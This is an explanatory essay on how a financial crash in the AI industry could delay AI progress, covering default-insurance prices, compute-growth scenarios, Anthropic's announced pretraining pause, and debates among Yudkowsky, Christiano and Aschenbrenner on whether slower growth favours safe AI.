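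The price of insurance against default gives a rough ranking. If investors expect to recover a fraction *R* of their money after a default, the yearly chance of default implied by the price is

*chance of default = insurance price ÷ (1 − R)*

The table assumes that investors would recover 40%. The prices come from an article written with AI assistance, The Culled Criterion's *The AI Boom Now Has Two Markets. Only One Is Flashing Red*, so they are less reliable than figures from an exchange.

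| Company | Yearly insurance price, share of debt covered | Implied yearly chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 3.56% | 6% |
| SoftBank | 5.01% | 8% |
| CoreWeave | 13.14% | 22% |

The true chances are probably lower, since sellers of insurance also charge for the risk they take. SoftBank's ranking matters to research because the company is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Suppliers may also be less able to help than in 2025. Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about investing in its customers and backing their loans.

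The richest companies would survive, but few could keep expanding on their own cash. In the third quarter, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in cash, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Without borrowing or using reserves, it would have had to cut those purchases by 45%. By Moltzen's figures, Oracle would have had to cut its purchases by about a fifth.

### Idle computing and researchers

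When a neocloud fails, its chips usually keep running under a new owner. Electricity for an Nvidia H100 and its supporting equipment costs roughly 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with staff and maintenance included, an owner who could no longer charge $2 an hour would do better to rent the chip out for 50 cents than to switch it off. Rental prices could therefore fall a long way in a glut.

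If the price of renting computing power fell, a lab could run more experiments for the same money, but only if it was free to switch to cheaper providers. Anthropic has committed to paying for some computing power even if it goes unused, so it would gain less from falling prices than a rival with shorter contracts. It might have to renegotiate with providers that were short of cash themselves.

Researchers who lost their jobs would mostly move to employers that still had money. After Hinton finished his doctoral work at Edinburgh in the 1970s, he had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to California. Transformer notes that the dot-com crash left many skilled developers available to start-ups at lower salaries. A short slump might therefore move experienced people around the field without losing their skills. In a longer slump, fewer students would enter the field, as happened in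 computer science after 2000.

### The case for a long delay

The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that only two forces drive AI progress: better chips and rising investment. On this view, investment depends on momentum and market mood. Once that momentum is gone, it will be hard to restore, and only the slow improvement of chips will drive progress.

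*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 essay, describes how a bear market could also slow progress. Investors would demand profits, and labs would move people and computing power from research to products such as customer service agents. Work on a superhuman AI researcher would be among the first projects to lose resources, because it would bring in no money until the system existed.

The essay predicted that labs would make this shift within 12 to 18 months. Instead they raised far more money and kept most of their computing for research. The choice between products and research is also less stark than the essay assumed, because models that write code are both a popular product and a research tool. But the bear market it described did not arrive in that time either, so nobody has yet seen how a frontier lab behaves when investors stop funding it.

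wolajacy's claim that lost momentum is hard to restore has some support in the AI winters, which lasted for years. Those funders had little to show for their money, though, whereas labs now have tens of billions of dollars of revenue. Investors who abandoned AI would have a reason to return as soon as prices looked low.

### The case for a short delay

David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital argued in *AI's $600B Question* (2024) that cheaper computing would hurt investors but help the companies that build with it. Croucher, writing about the November sell-off, similarly argues that AI can thrive while many of the companies that finance it falter. A reader replying to *Finance and AI Timelines* expected frontier research to continue inside profitable technology companies or with government money, and pointed out that Google was already at or near the frontier.

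This case is strongest if computing now used for other things can be moved to research. The five leading developers use roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing for research, so in principle they could more than double their research without anyone building a new data center.

Suppose the world's stock of AI computing is 100 units at the end of 2026, after tripling in a year. Chips improve by 30% a year, and none retire. Without a crash, spending grows by 40% a year, close to what the largest companies plan for 2027. With a crash, spending falls by half in 2027, stays at that level in 2028, and then grows by 40% a year again.

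| End of year | Computing without a crash | Computing with a crash | Delay in computing | Share of all computing that research needs to stay on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 222 | 144 | 7 months | 31% |
| 2028 | 444 | 200 | 14 months | 44% |
| 2029 | 848 | 303 | 19 months | 56% |
| 2030 | 1,583 | 491 | 22 months | 65% |

The delay starts small because the cut reduces only the number of new chips. It keeps growing after spending recovers and eventually reaches about two years and three months, since each year's purchases remain that far behind.

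The last column shows how long labs could avoid the delay by taking computing from other uses. They would have to raise research's share from 20% to 31% in the first year, which seems possible if rents fall and labs still have cash. By 2030 research would need almost two-thirds of the world's AI computing, while labs would also rely on customers who need computing of their own. The case for a short delay is therefore convincing for a year or two but much weaker after that.

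Spending might take longer to fall by half than assumed, because many data centers are already under construction with signed contracts. But chips might improve by less than the assumed 30% a year, because chip makers would have less to spend on their own research.

How much a fall in funding delays AI milestones depends mostly on when they were due. The AI Futures Project's model predicts AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all tasks in about July 2027. A crash that began in January would have set computing back by only about three months by then. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of that model in which AI improves more slowly at research that is hard to evaluate. It puts the same milestone in February 2029, when the setback would be about 14 months. By Erdil's median of 2040, the setback would have reached its full length of more than two years. Labor from AI researchers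 could shorten all of these delays.

Forecasts like these do not include the risk of a crash. ronbodkin notes that both models use a fixed projection of computing growth, about 180% a year in the variant, which seemed reasonable for two years "absent a market crash." Transformer makes the same criticism of AGI forecasts in general. A 30% chance of a crash delaying a milestone by 14 months would make its expected date about four months later.

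### A pause by a lab that still has money

A lab can also slow down by choice. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment.

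Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay, though he thought this figure slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use any better algorithms found in the meantime.

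*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" compared with one American lab's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A six-week delay could halve a lab's three-month lead while hardly changing when someone develops a dangerous model.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the pretraining delay, because it would slow every round of AI-assisted research. If the company kept the rule throughout the transition to much more capable AI, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and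 finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates do not suggest that a crash would be just as harmless, because Anthropic kept its chips, staff and cash, whereas a lab in a crash could lose some of each. The announcement is more useful as a test of wolajacy's belief that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not see a six-week pause as a threat to the company, but they might react differently to a year-long, industry-wide pause.

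### Yudkowsky on slow growth

Some people who worry about AI would welcome slower progress whatever the cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of this argument on LessWrong in *Do Earths with Slower Economic Growth Have a Better Chance at FAI?* (2013). "FAI" means friendly AI, which is AI that is safe and shares human goals.

Yudkowsky saw the future as a race between safe and unsafe AI. He thought safe AI needed a long chain of insights, each depending on the one before, so adding people would not speed it up much. He thought builders of unsafe AI could divide the work among many teams and use more computing in place of understanding. Economic growth would pay for more teams and computing, so he expected it to help unsafe AI more. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy, and expected that any attempt would have little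 effect and carry its own risks.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that slow growth favors safe AI depends on safety research being less sensitive to money than other AI research. Suppose safe AI takes 20 steps of a year each, regardless of funding, while unsafe AI takes 16 years in a fast-growing economy or 22 in a slow one. Safe AI then arrives first if growth is slow. But if a shortage of money slows safety research by the same proportion, safe AI takes 27.5 years and unsafe AI still arrives first.

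Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that general progress makes much difference to the long-run outcome. In *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), he reasoned that it brings forward both new dangers and the means of dealing with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which models a society that spends more on safety as it gets richer, because people come to value survival more than extra consumption. In his model, risk rises at first and later falls, so an economy that stagnates partway may stay in danger for longer. This argument holds only if spending can reduce risk, which Yudkowsky disputed.

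Safety research has become more dependent on money since 2013. Much of it now takes place inside frontier labs and requires their best models and a lot of computing power. Anthropic could afford to move 100 people to alignment and other projects less than two weeks after the largest share sale in history. A lab that was short of money might move them to products instead.

A crash also differs from slow growth in that it can end abruptly. If a well-funded lab bought cheap computing from bankrupt owners, its research could speed up just when safety researchers had expected more time. People also disagree about how much the extra time would help. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and the two-year crash would provide about that much. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement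 with China.
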